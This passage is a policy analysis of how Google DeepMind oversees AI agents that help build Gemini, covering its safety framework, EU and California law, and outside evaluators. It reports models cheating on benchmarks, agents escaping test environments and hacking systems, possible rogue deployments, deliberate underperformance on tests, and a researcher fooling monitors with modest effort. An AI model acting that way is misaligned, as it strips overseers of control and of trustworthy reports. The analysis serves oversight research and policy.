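Evidence on how these models behave is mixed. According to O’Shei (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon pairs automated patching with exploits*, Google reported that Carbon's successful attempts to cheat on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0 fell to zero and that it made half as many unsupported claims as Argon. On a different test, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* records that Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. These results are relevant to assessing misalignment risk, because the framework tells Google to consider a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, but they don't establish whether Carbon or Neon has reached a level.

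### Can the acceleration level give warning in time?

The automation level depends on what a model can do, so a test could detect the ability before anyone uses it. The acceleration level is met only after Google has used a model in its research and seen progress speed up, and by then some of the extra progress is already in the next model.

Google's capability index gives a rough idea of the delay. Suppose AI doubles Gemini's rate of improvement from 0.1 points a month to 0.2. The gap between the newest model and the old trend would then grow by 0.1 points a month. Google found no significant acceleration when Argon was about 0.3 points above the trend, so a doubling could go unrecognised for three months. If the next large model arrives four months after that, Gemini will have made 14 months of progress, at the old rate, in seven months. If reaching security level 3 then takes another six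 months, Gemini will have made 26 months of progress in 13 months.

The four months and the six months are invented, but the first three months come from Argon's actual lead. A smaller speedup over a longer period could have produced the same lead, and one score isn't enough to tell which happened.

Google DeepMind puts no number on "substantially" either. Suppose it set its level at a speedup of 2 times and its alert at 1.5. METR's estimate for Anthropic had an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and Google could not tell from an estimate that imprecise which threshold it had crossed. "Historical rates" is vague too. If progress gets 30% faster every year and Google always compares it with the year before, it will never see more than a 30% speedup, even though progress after three years would be 2.2 times as fast as at the start.

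Google DeepMind's main answer to the problem of timing is the gap between the alert and the level, which it calls a safety buffer. It may also test more often or adjust its alerts if progress makes the buffer too small. For a level that depends on ability, the buffer needs to be at least

rate of improvement × time between tests

If a model improves by 0.1 points a month and Google tests it every four months, the buffer is 0.4 points. If the model starts improving twice as fast, it uses up the buffer in two months, and Google would have to test twice as often to keep up. But Google would first have to notice the change, and the tests that measure it would come too late.

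Its second answer, that Google DeepMind can use tests of research ability alongside its records of actual progress, is better because ability should usually rise before progress does. If agents went from completing half of their engineering tasks to nearly all of them, Google could strengthen security before the index moved. The framework also allows safeguards before a model reaches a level, although it leaves the timing to Google.

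There are reasons to keep the measure of real progress as well. A model can do well on tests and still contribute little to research, because its ideas are poor or compute is scarce. A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which Google considered in the Argon report's chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It would be harder to fake a lack of progress across a whole laboratory for months. Even a late alarm at the acceleration level might come before models reach the automation level, where the potential harm is greater, though no one knows how long before.

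The measure has another weakness that testing new models more often would not fix. Google DeepMind expects acceleration to come more from systems of models integrated with workflows than from a model alone, and uses this to argue against even stricter security at the acceleration level. If it is right about the source, as it probably is, a laboratory could reach that level without a new model. Suppose Google spends six months rebuilding its research tools so that agents are no longer slowed down by software designed for people. The same Gemini might then speed up research far more than it did when Google assessed it. The main triggers for a new assessment are new models and better versions of existing ones, so a change in the tools around a model could go unexamined until the next release.

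### What the framework requires of people

The framework requires people to make certain decisions but does not require continuous oversight. After a model reaches a critical level, the governance function must approve a safety case before the model can automate research. After a model reaches the stealth level, Google must periodically reassess the risk of misalignment. Almost everything between those decisions depends on judgement. The framework does not set a minimum share of agents' plans that people must read, specify which experiments need approval, or state a condition for halting a training run.

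Even chain-of-thought monitoring, the safeguard that Kavukcuoglu emphasised on the podcast, is conditional. Google DeepMind mentions using it in high-risk cases as an example of what the company would add at the stealth level if it found the risk from internal use unacceptable without such monitoring. The framework has no rule against rewarding the chain of thought in training.

Leaving so much open is defensible up to a point. People might not be able to keep up if they had to approve every experiment, and a detailed rule can also encourage them to follow the procedure without exercising judgment. But the framework could still set a minimum, such as requiring a named person to approve each increase in the agents' compute.

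The difference between the framework and Kavukcuoglu's promise is clearest at the automation level. A model at that level could do all the work of a research team without people. The framework does not forbid Google from using it that way if security is adequate and the governance function accepts the safety case. In Faisal's account, Kavukcuoglu promised that Google would never completely give up oversight of the improvement process. Nothing in the framework requires Google to keep that promise. Google DeepMind reviews the framework at least once a year, so it has to decide by about April 2027 whether to add such a requirement.

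## Who outside Google can check the oversight

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both require Google to document how it manages severe risks from its models, and both let officials see information that the public can't. Google DeepMind can't change these requirements the way it can change its own framework. Outside evaluators can test Google's claims, but mostly only as far as Google gives them access.

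The strictest EU duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Google signed a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 that explains how to meet these duties. SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Google does not publish Gemini's training compute, but Gemini 4 is very probably over both compute thresholds.

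| What Google must write | Who sees it | Does it cover research agents that run on an unreleased model? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (AI Act) | The EU's AI Office, on request | Not until the model goes on the EU market |
| Safety and security framework (EU code) | The AI Office in full; the public may get a summary | Partly, because it must provide for risk assessment during development |
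| Model report (EU code) | The AI Office, normally by the release date; the public may get a summary | Only afterwards |
| Frontier AI framework (SB 53) | The public, with redactions | Yes, it must explain how Google manages risks from internal use |
| Transparency report (SB 53) | The public, by the release date | Only afterwards |
| Summaries of risk assessments for internal use (SB 53) | California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months unless Google sets another reasonable schedule | Yes |
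| Reports of critical safety incidents (SB 53) | The same office, normally within 15 days | Yes |

### What the European Commission can find out

The model report is the most useful EU document for checking self-improvement. Under the code, it must describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. So if Argon went on sale in the EU on 13 October, Google should have told the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, roughly how it was using Argon in Gemini's development. The public still knows very little about this. But the description could be two sentences long, and the code doesn't require Google to state how many of its agents' plans a person reads.

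The code may also clarify who belongs to the "appropriate governance function", which Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework mentions without naming its members. Signatories have to state who is responsible for overseeing and managing systemic risk, and the AI Office gets the unredacted version.

Loss of control is one of four risks that the code requires every signatory to consider, so Google cannot dismiss it as too speculative to assess. The code lists autonomous creation or improvement of AI models among its possible causes.

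Google DeepMind says in its framework that it involves external parties in testing "where required or appropriate". The code requires independent evaluators to test a model for systemic risks unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the company looked early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. The second exception matters because few organisations can judge whether an AI agent is undermining a training run.

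Google has had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model through its programming interface or source code, and appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, 3% would be more than $10 billion.

The Commission can also require a company to reduce a serious risk, or take a model off the European market. Losing that market would be expensive for Google, but it would not by itself stop an agent running experiments in an American data centre.

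### The research exemption

Lawyers disagree about how much of this applies before a model's release. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development on AI models before they go on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that developers are still using for research or prototyping.

This became a practical question in autumn 2026, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argued that the exemption meant the law did not cover such testing. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as that month. The outcome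 matters to Google because Gemini has also escaped from a test environment.

The Act's text offers several arguments for reading the exemption narrowly, none of them conclusive:

- Article 55 tells developers to assess systemic risks that stem from a model's *development*, as well as from its sale and use. That would be odd if development were always exempt. However, it could mean only that a company must look back at the development of a model once it sells it.
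- Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The same recital then excludes models used only for research before they go on the market. A recital also can't override an article.
- The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that hacks a company has certainly reached the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which is a poor description of an escape.

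Whether the exemption applies to Gemini agents depends largely on which model they run on. If they run on Argon and help train its successor, their work is hard to describe as research before release, because Argon is already on the market. The successor is still in development, so the exemption probably covers work on it. If Google moves its agents to the successor before launch, the Act could have the same gap as Google's own framework, with the newest and least familiar model doing research before the full duties apply.

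Google agreed to lighter tests at intervals during development when it signed the code, which narrows this gap in practice. But if a court reads the exemption broadly, the Commission might not be able to punish Google for skipping them.

### SB 53 and use inside the company

California's law is much clearer about internal use. A large developer's published framework must explain how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards before deciding to use a model extensively internally. The law doesn't define "extensively", but giving agents a share of the compute for the next Gemini would be a reasonable example.

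The summaries sent to the Office of Emergency Services are the closest thing in either law to regular outside review of research agents. They are exempt from California's public records law, and they contain much less than the assessments they summarize. The law requires a summary of "any" assessment, so a company that made none would seem to have nothing to send, though it would probably be breaking its own framework, which is also a violation.

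SB 53 sets few safety standards of its own and mostly requires companies to follow the ones they publish. California therefore has nothing to enforce where Google DeepMind's framework sets no rule, such as on how many plans people must read. More specific rules would give the state more ways to penalise Google, so the company has a perverse incentive to keep them vague.

SB 53 also sets a high threshold for harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. An agent that gives a baseline too few training steps falls far below that threshold. An agent that deceived Google to get around its monitoring might reach it. Google would have to report the deception if it happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially higher catastrophic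 risk, but someone at Google would first have to notice it.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. Kavukcuoglu's promise never to give up oversight completely could fall under this rule if Google had already done so when he spoke. The rule would be much harder to apply if Google changed its position later. The law also excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

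The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than two minutes of Alphabet's revenue, so the publicity would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

SB 53's protection for whistleblowers could be its most effective part, because an employee can know whether reviewers are reading the agents' plans. The law protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel. But these protections are part of California's labour law, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so an employee there may not be able to rely on them.

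### Who has tested Gemini

Britain has no law requiring Google to submit its models for testing, so the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, depends on voluntary access. The institute has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows what can go wrong with a voluntary system. Google released the model on 25 March 2025 and told *Time* that it had shared it with the institute only after the release. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) covered a complaint about the "minimal" model card, which lacked substantive detail on outside testing, and about Google's refusal to confirm whether government agencies had taken part. Google replied that the institute and other third parties check its models, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". That could be true even if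 the testing took place only after release, which was much of what the critics objected to.

Google became somewhat more open after that. A comment on thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, complained that Google had not named the outside testers of Gemini 3, and argued that named testers could at least confirm the basic facts. In December 2025, Google DeepMind named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as firms that had tested its models, including Gemini 3, and announced a closer research partnership with the UK institute.

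Google's October 2026 report on Argon covers independent outside testing in general, and separately for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. In those three areas, the main worry is that someone outside Google might misuse Gemini. A tester with access only to the model can learn a lot about that risk by trying to get dangerous help from it. But a tester needs to see Google's monitoring to find out whether Google would notice one of its own agents misbehaving.

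An outside organisation has come closer to that at least once. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and to unpublished information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the main conclusions for the four companies together:

- Agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without people's knowledge or permission.
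- They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down.
- More robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months.

METR also obtained information that bears on Kavukcuoglu's main safeguard. The companies said they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Details of the models' architecture showed that none of the companies' best models could do long step-by-step reasoning without writing it down. The architectural evidence is stronger, since the first point rests on the companies' word. The assessment covered February and March 2026, so both points predate Argon's release and Kavukcuoglu's public comments about agents controlling compute.

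METR argued that assessing a whole company at intervals is a more promising way to check for misalignment than assessing one model at its release. This is especially true of self-improvement, because the work that needs checking happens between releases. Google's participation counts in its favour, but one assessment early in the year can't establish how Google supervises its agents in December.

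Google does not appear to have disclosed what its outside testers may publish or whether it can veto their findings. However, METR did publish its conclusions about the four companies, including Google.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) places Google DeepMind in the top three, along with OpenAI and the leader, Anthropic. But the index compares companies with each other, and a company could outrank most of its rivals and still supervise its agents badly. Its survey of companies had 16 questions on whistleblowing and only three on internal deployments.

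### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Google's two main rivals went further in autumn 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
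|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Six METR staff | Four organisations |
| What they can see | Much of what an employee can | What falls within each one's agreed scope |
| What they can publish | Their own reports, which Anthropic can't veto | Their own reports |
| What the company can hold back | Narrow redactions | Confidential information; it can also request a delay |

Anthropic's arrangement is deeper than OpenAI's but narrower. An agreed scope limits assessors, because one who has permission to study one monitoring system may not be able to follow a problem into another. But four organisations are less likely to share a blind spot than six colleagues. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

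A search on 5 December 2026 found no announcement of anything similar from Google. METR lists Google DeepMind among the companies it has piloted risk assessments with. Its home page also features tests of the systems that monitor internal agents at Anthropic and OpenAI, but none at Google.

Those tests show why access matters. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI, and could disable or fool the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, which supports reading agents' chains of thought. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. Google's monitoring may be better than either company's, but no outsider has published a test that would show it.

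Such a test takes time as well as access. Suppose an evaluator adds 50 plans with known faults to those that Google's agents produce, and the monitor catches all 50. Its true miss rate could still be nearly 6%, because a monitor with that miss rate would have a 5% chance of catching them all. To rule out a miss rate above 1% with the same confidence, the monitor would have to catch all of about 300 faulty plans, each realistic enough that it might be missed. Google could run the test itself, but outsiders are more likely to plant faults that its staff had not thought of.

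Outside review can also improve a company's written argument. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's case about the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), it had access to five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines of the updated review. Google's equivalent claim is that AI has not significantly accelerated its research from end to end. Outsiders can't see most of the data behind that claim, so a similar review would be more useful to them than another statement from Google.

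Anthropic compared its METR evaluators to resident bank examiners. The comparison fits their daily work but overstates their power. A bank examiner works for a regulator, and the bank can't end the arrangement because it dislikes a report. METR has no such legal authority. Without a legal right of entry, it relies on AI companies for access, and it also relies on them for free use of their models. It therefore has to stay on reasonable terms with them and could lose future work if it writes a very critical report.

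### Why companies limit access

The companies have good reasons to be careful. Anyone who can read the agents' plans for the next Gemini can learn Google's research strategy, and METR also works inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Even an evaluator who never leaks a document might find it hard to forget that one laboratory's favourite idea has already failed at another. Both laws recognise this problem. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, provided they justify the redactions and keep the originals for five years.

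Security is a separate concern, because each additional person with employee-like access has an account that an attacker could steal. The next model could also learn how to evade a monitoring system if published details of the system end up in that model's training data.

These concerns justify limits on who gets access and what they publish, but they don't require a company to keep evaluators out. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. An evaluator can study the monitoring without access to the weights. OpenAI already gives outsiders early versions of models, a practice that its *Strengthening safety with external testing* dates to GPT-4, which came out in 2023.

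Google gave METR access to its best internal models in early 2026, so it evidently considered the risks of a single assessment manageable. Having outside evaluators there permanently would be riskier and more of a nuisance, especially for a laboratory in a hurry, but it would also let them see which safeguards Google drops when a release is late.

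## Whether leading and overseeing are compatible

A company that wants to be first has a reason to drop safeguards that slow it down, so it matters what Kavukcuoglu meant by calling leadership "priority zero". He may have meant that it comes before every other aim, including oversight, or that it comes first among Google's business goals, with oversight as a limit on all of them.

Putting leadership above everything and treating oversight as a limit would usually look the same from outside. They differ when Google can't both lead and oversee, for example if reviewers need two more weeks to check the agents' work on a new Gemini and OpenAI is about to release a better model. Google would cut the review short if leadership came first, but would finish it and possibly lose the lead if oversight were a limit.

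### What "priority zero" probably means

The phrase "priority zero" probably comes from the labels software teams put on their work. Engineers do a "P0" job before anything else, but they still have to follow the company's rules on testing and security. Used this way, the phrase ranks leading above other projects without overriding the rules. Kavukcuoglu's reported promise never to give up oversight completely also sounds like a limit, because it doesn't depend on what competitors do. So the remarks fit the second reading better.

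But the limit is so low that it would seldom stop anything. Google could keep the promise by having one person approve one decision a month, then put leading ahead of all other oversight. In practice, that would be close to the first reading. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework isn't much firmer, since it lets the company accept weaker security if that matches what its competitors do.

Kavukcuoglu described one stricter rule in his other 2026 interviews. He said on the November podcast that Google DeepMind does not reward its agents' chains of thought. The company therefore gives up any performance it could have gained by rewarding them.

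이 (2026) emphasizes speed in *구글 딥마인드 수장 “AI 선두권 복귀”…AGI 개발 속도*, an account of the November interview for the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. Kavukcuoglu said Google was back in the leading group and dismissed the view that it trails Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind also wants to pick up speed on AGI, relying on its top researchers and its capacity to invest. The Korean phrase translated here as "pick up speed" can also mean "press ahead", so it isn't firm evidence of a plan to go faster, though either meaning would be an odd way to describe a company preparing to wait for its reviewers.

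### Google's position in the race

Google led, fell behind and caught up again within a year, so even a two-week delay probably feels like a setback there. *Nothing is on Fire at Google* (Dias, 2026) reports that in February, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 by four points on Artificial Analysis's index and cost less than half as much to run. Google then missed its June date for Gemini 3.5 Pro. *Pichai Says Google Needs Gemini 4 To Compete At The Frontier* (Southern, 2026) reports that in July, Pichai named coding as an area to improve and said Google needed Gemini 4 for the next frontier. He denied that Google was losing the race.

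Money is less of a problem. Alphabet's second-quarter revenue was $119.8 billion, and its cloud business grew 82%, according to *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters* (Stanciuc, 2026). The News International reports that Alphabet plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year. That is about $560 million a day. The Next Web reported in October that this spending had pushed the company's free cash flow below zero. Even so, a thousand reviewers at $500,000 a year each would cost less per year than Alphabet spends on infrastructure in a day.

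Google also showed that it can wait when it held back Gemini 3.5 Pro for months while its rivals were ahead. Dias cites a Bloomberg report that the model's coding fell short of internal goals and that an attempt to fix it with different training data had disappointed. Argon, by comparison, went from limited to general release in 13 days. These numbers don't measure how much Google cares about quality and safety, because some safety testing came before the limited release, and a model that was bad at coding would have sold badly anyway. But Google evidently accepts a long delay when a model misses a target it takes seriously, and it has published few such targets for oversight.

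### The case that the aims fit

James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, said the only AI race the company wants to join is the race to get the technology right, according to ifeng Tech's *DeepMind联合创始人警告* (2026). This removes the conflict between leading and overseeing by redefining the race. Others have given better reasons to think the two aims are compatible.

One argument that leading and overseeing are compatible is that a lead gives a company time for oversight. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian countries. The same applies to a laboratory. If Google is two months ahead, it can spend two months checking its agents' work and still be first, while a laboratory that is behind falls further behind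 with every check. But a lead allows more oversight only if the company is willing to give up some of that lead, and a company whose top priority is staying ahead will be reluctant to do so.

Leaders can also set standards. In his July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis argues that the United States is well placed to start a testing regime because of its economic and technical standing. A leading company has similar influence. In their essay on transparent reasoning, Google DeepMind's Shah and Dragan argued that the industry can keep building more capable models if developers design them to be transparent. If the best model in the world were a Gemini whose reasoning people could read, competitors would find it harder to claim that such a model was impossible.

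However, a leader can also lower standards. Shah and Dragan wrote partly in response to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which they thought showed a worrying decline in transparency. They also wrote that competition may weaken companies' incentive to be transparent, and that regulation could help.

The most practical argument that leading and overseeing are compatible is that reliability is part of success. Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, suggested judging AI companies the way people judge airlines, by whether they are on time and haven't crashed, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). By that standard, Google has its own reasons to catch its research agents' mistakes. An agent that reports a lucky run as a discovery wastes compute, and so does every later experiment that builds on it.

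Google's coding figures give some support to this view. The News International reports that the share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but around 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. Engineers supervise the AI without having to be told, because the work goes badly otherwise.

But this kind of oversight depends on the agents needing help, so it will shrink as they improve. It also doesn't cover faults that make Gemini look better, such as shorter reasoning that costs less but is harder to monitor. Airlines lose customers after a crash, but Gemini users can't tell whether anyone read the plans of the agents that helped build the model.

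### What a review costs

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, supports slower development. He wrote that safety cases and monitoring "have significant costs", though he thought them well worth it (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). They require compute, and Hassabis said in February that even Google hadn't had enough of it for two frontier projects at once (Lichtenberg, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, 2026). A model that reviews the agents' plans uses some of the compute the agents could have used for experiments.

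Delay may matter more. Suppose agents work in rounds, each building on the last, and people take three days to review each round before the next can start. If a round takes *T* days and the review takes *r* days, each cycle lasts *T* + *r* days instead of *T*. The share of the pace that the laboratory loses is

loss = *r* / (*T* + *r*)

With 30-day rounds, a three-day review takes up 3/33 of each cycle, or about 9%. If better agents cut the round to five days, the same review takes up 3/8, or about 38%.

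Over a year, a laboratory with 30-day rounds and no reviews completes about 12 rounds, while one with reviews completes 11 and ends the year 33 days behind. With five-day rounds, they complete 73 and 46, and the laboratory with reviews ends the year 137 days behind, which is more than Argon's estimated three-month lead over Google's own trend. The calculation unrealistically assumes that every round is equally valuable, but even without that assumption, reviews cause a longer delay as rounds get shorter.

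This also limits how long a lead can make up for the time spent on oversight. A company with a 60-day lead can do 20 three-day reviews before it uses up that lead. With one review after each round, the lead lasts 660 days if rounds take 30 days, but only 160 if they take five. So the faster AI improves AI, the sooner a company has to choose between keeping its lead and continuing its reviews.

One solution is to let the agents keep working while people review the previous round. The laboratory then loses time only when the review finds a serious fault, because it must discard the three days of work that followed. If this happens in one round out of ten, the average loss is 0.3 days a round. Repairing the fault takes the same time under either arrangement, so the table excludes repair time.

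| Length of a research round | Pace lost if agents wait for the review | Pace lost if agents carry on during it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 9% | 1% |
| 10 days | 23% | 3% |
| 5 days | 38% | 6% |
| 1 day | 75% | 23% |

Reviewing alongside the work removes most of the conflict when rounds last five days or more. When rounds last one day, the loss is large again, and the laboratory needs three review teams at once because a new round finishes before reviewers have checked the last one. Reviewers' time is already scarce. AI could help them review faster, but they would have to cut a review from three days to half a day to keep the loss at 9% with five-day rounds.

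Letting the agents carry on also means losing the chance to prevent a harmful action, and it is risky if the faulty round produced the agent now running the next round.

A sensible compromise would be to make agents wait for review only before steps that are hard to reverse, such as a large training run or a big increase in their compute. If one five-day round in ten ended with such a step, and the other nine were reviewed while work continued, the laboratory would slow by about 10%. Google DeepMind could probably accept that delay, though its framework does not require these waits.

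### Rivals who may not wait

Hassabis wrote in July that the field needs "time and space" to mitigate the technical risks and was not giving itself either. He said AI companies and countries were in an intense commercial and geopolitical race, and that the technology was advancing faster than people's understanding of it. He was still running Google DeepMind at the time, so he was describing his own laboratory as well.

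*חוקר מגוגל דייפמיינד מזהיר* (וייזברג, 2026) reports that Bilal Chughtai, who worked at Google DeepMind on making AI act as people intend, resigned and warned in September that AI's capabilities were advancing faster than anyone's ability to control it. He called for slower development and more openness. The News International's *Former Google DeepMind researcher warns autonomous AI could wipe out humanity* (2026) describes him as urging a coordinated global slowdown, which would address the problem of Google losing ground if it slows down alone.

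Others see the same race as a reason not to slow down. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, highlighted the argument that slowing down lets adversaries without such scruples catch up. President Trump has also warned that tighter safety rules could give China an edge, according to Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War*.

This objection is strongest against a long pause. Amodei replied that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. On the figures above, a 6% slowdown takes about three weeks a year, much less than the months Google lost on Gemini 3.5 Pro. A 38% slowdown is harder to dismiss. So how strong the objection is depends on how Google does its reviews as well as on how fast its rivals are moving.

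Another problem is that Google judges itself. Hassabis's proposed standards body would have a mostly independent board, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He wants it eventually to write its own secret tests, so that laboratories can't tune their models to pass. These measures would make little sense if he thought companies could be left to assess themselves.

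The outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI help because they don't answer to the person in charge of the launch, and Google has announced nothing similar. Some technology leaders resent the suggestion that their companies can't ensure safety on their own. They have a point about expertise, since Google's researchers will usually spot a bad experiment on Gemini sooner than an outsider would. But someone who knows that a result is doubtful may still be unwilling to delay a launch over it.

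### What other companies have put in writing

Microsoft has written down the ranking that Kavukcuoglu left unclear. In September it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, which puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, the models must accept shutdown and fail a task rather than get around the rules.

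Suppose a research agent's monitoring system crashes halfway through an experiment, and the agent could finish by moving the job to a machine without monitoring. Under Microsoft's code, it has to stop. A rule against giving up oversight *completely* wouldn't settle whether it could continue, because people would still be monitoring the other agents.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a related argument in October. He said companies should treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. The Next Web reported this in *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026).

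Microsoft's ranking is clearer than Google's, but it covers the behaviour of a model rather than the decisions of the company. Even if an agent always stopped when told to, Microsoft could employ too few people to notice when it needed stopping, or launch a model before they had finished checking it. The code was also only a draft. Microsoft was not yet using it in training, so the ranking had not yet required the company to give anything up. A revised version is due to guide development from 2027.

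OpenAI has come closer to saying whether leading or oversight comes first for the company itself. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote in September that OpenAI would support international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, even if that held back its models' abilities. He also wanted shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. But his position concerns what governments and laboratories should do together, and it doesn't commit OpenAI to slow down before others do. Kavukcuoglu's promise at least applies to Google whatever its rivals do.

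### Slowing down together

If every laboratory accepted the same delay, none would fall behind by being careful. Google's leaders have supported this idea more openly than Kavukcuoglu's interview suggests. In July, Hassabis proposed a US standards body that could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if necessary. He modelled it on FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Laboratories would at first share their models with it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Later, the models would have to pass its tests before laboratories could sell them in the United States. Hassabis told Axios that the heads of the other major laboratories broadly agreed.

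The testing period alone would do little to control self-improvement. While the standards body tested a model for 30 days, agents using the same model could complete six more five-day rounds. But Hassabis also called for strong safeguards to keep control of self-improving systems, and the power to coordinate a slowdown could apply to research inside the companies.

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay arguing that companies should pace the development of advanced AI. Altman and Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, endorsed it within hours. Hassabis wrote that evening that the details needed work but "the direction is correct". DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg said AI's abilities must not get ahead of safety, and that Amodei's proposal to slow releases without fully stopping research was worth considering.

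But Kavukcuoglu now makes the daily decisions, and the account of his interview two months later is about speeding up. He may agree with Hassabis and have been answering different questions. Pacing would also be compatible with "priority zero" if everyone slowed down equally and Google stayed ahead.

But a delay of the same length for every laboratory would slow the fastest one the most. Suppose Google's rounds take five days and a competitor's take ten. Without reviews, Google completes 73 a year and the competitor 36 or 37, so Google works twice as fast. If both have to wait three days for review after every round, they complete about 46 and 28, and Google is only 1.6 times as fast. A company that aims to lead therefore has a reason to resist a fixed delay.

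Amodei also proposed an international "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. He ranked it as harder to agree on than a ban on obviously dangerous uses or shared testing before release, and compared it to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating those treaties. Compliance would be difficult to check because, although satellites can photograph a missile silo, a data centre looks the same from above whether its chips are answering customers or training the next model.

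Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposes a coordinated slowdown. Each of the other companies might prefer that everyone wait three days, but might still skip its own reviews if it expected Meta to do the same.

### The antitrust obstacle

Competitors who agree to slow down may also break competition law. If two companies agree to improve their products more slowly, customers pay the same price for something worse, and a court may not excuse the agreement because its motive was safety. Amodei therefore wants the US government to grant a waiver so that laboratories can coordinate. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, points out that Europe has no equivalent authority that could be asked for one.

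Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. US courts usually want evidence of an actual agreement, and similar public statements are rarely enough. American law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government to regulate them, which would cover much of Hassabis's campaign for a standards body. But a lawsuit can be expensive even for the winner, and the prospect of another could make executives reluctant to discuss details.

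The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question about a formal exemption opposed one but welcomed guidance from regulators. A body like the one Hassabis proposed might avoid the problem if Congress gave it clear authority, since the companies would then be following a rule rather than making a private deal.

None of this stops Google from acting alone. A company may slow its own research whenever it likes, so Google needs no waiver to hire reviewers or make agents wait before a large training run. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without the government, and wrote that if they didn't, he would regard the whole campaign as an attempt at regulatory capture. His motives differ from Altman's, but it is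 fair to put the same challenge to Google.

### Governments' calls for human control

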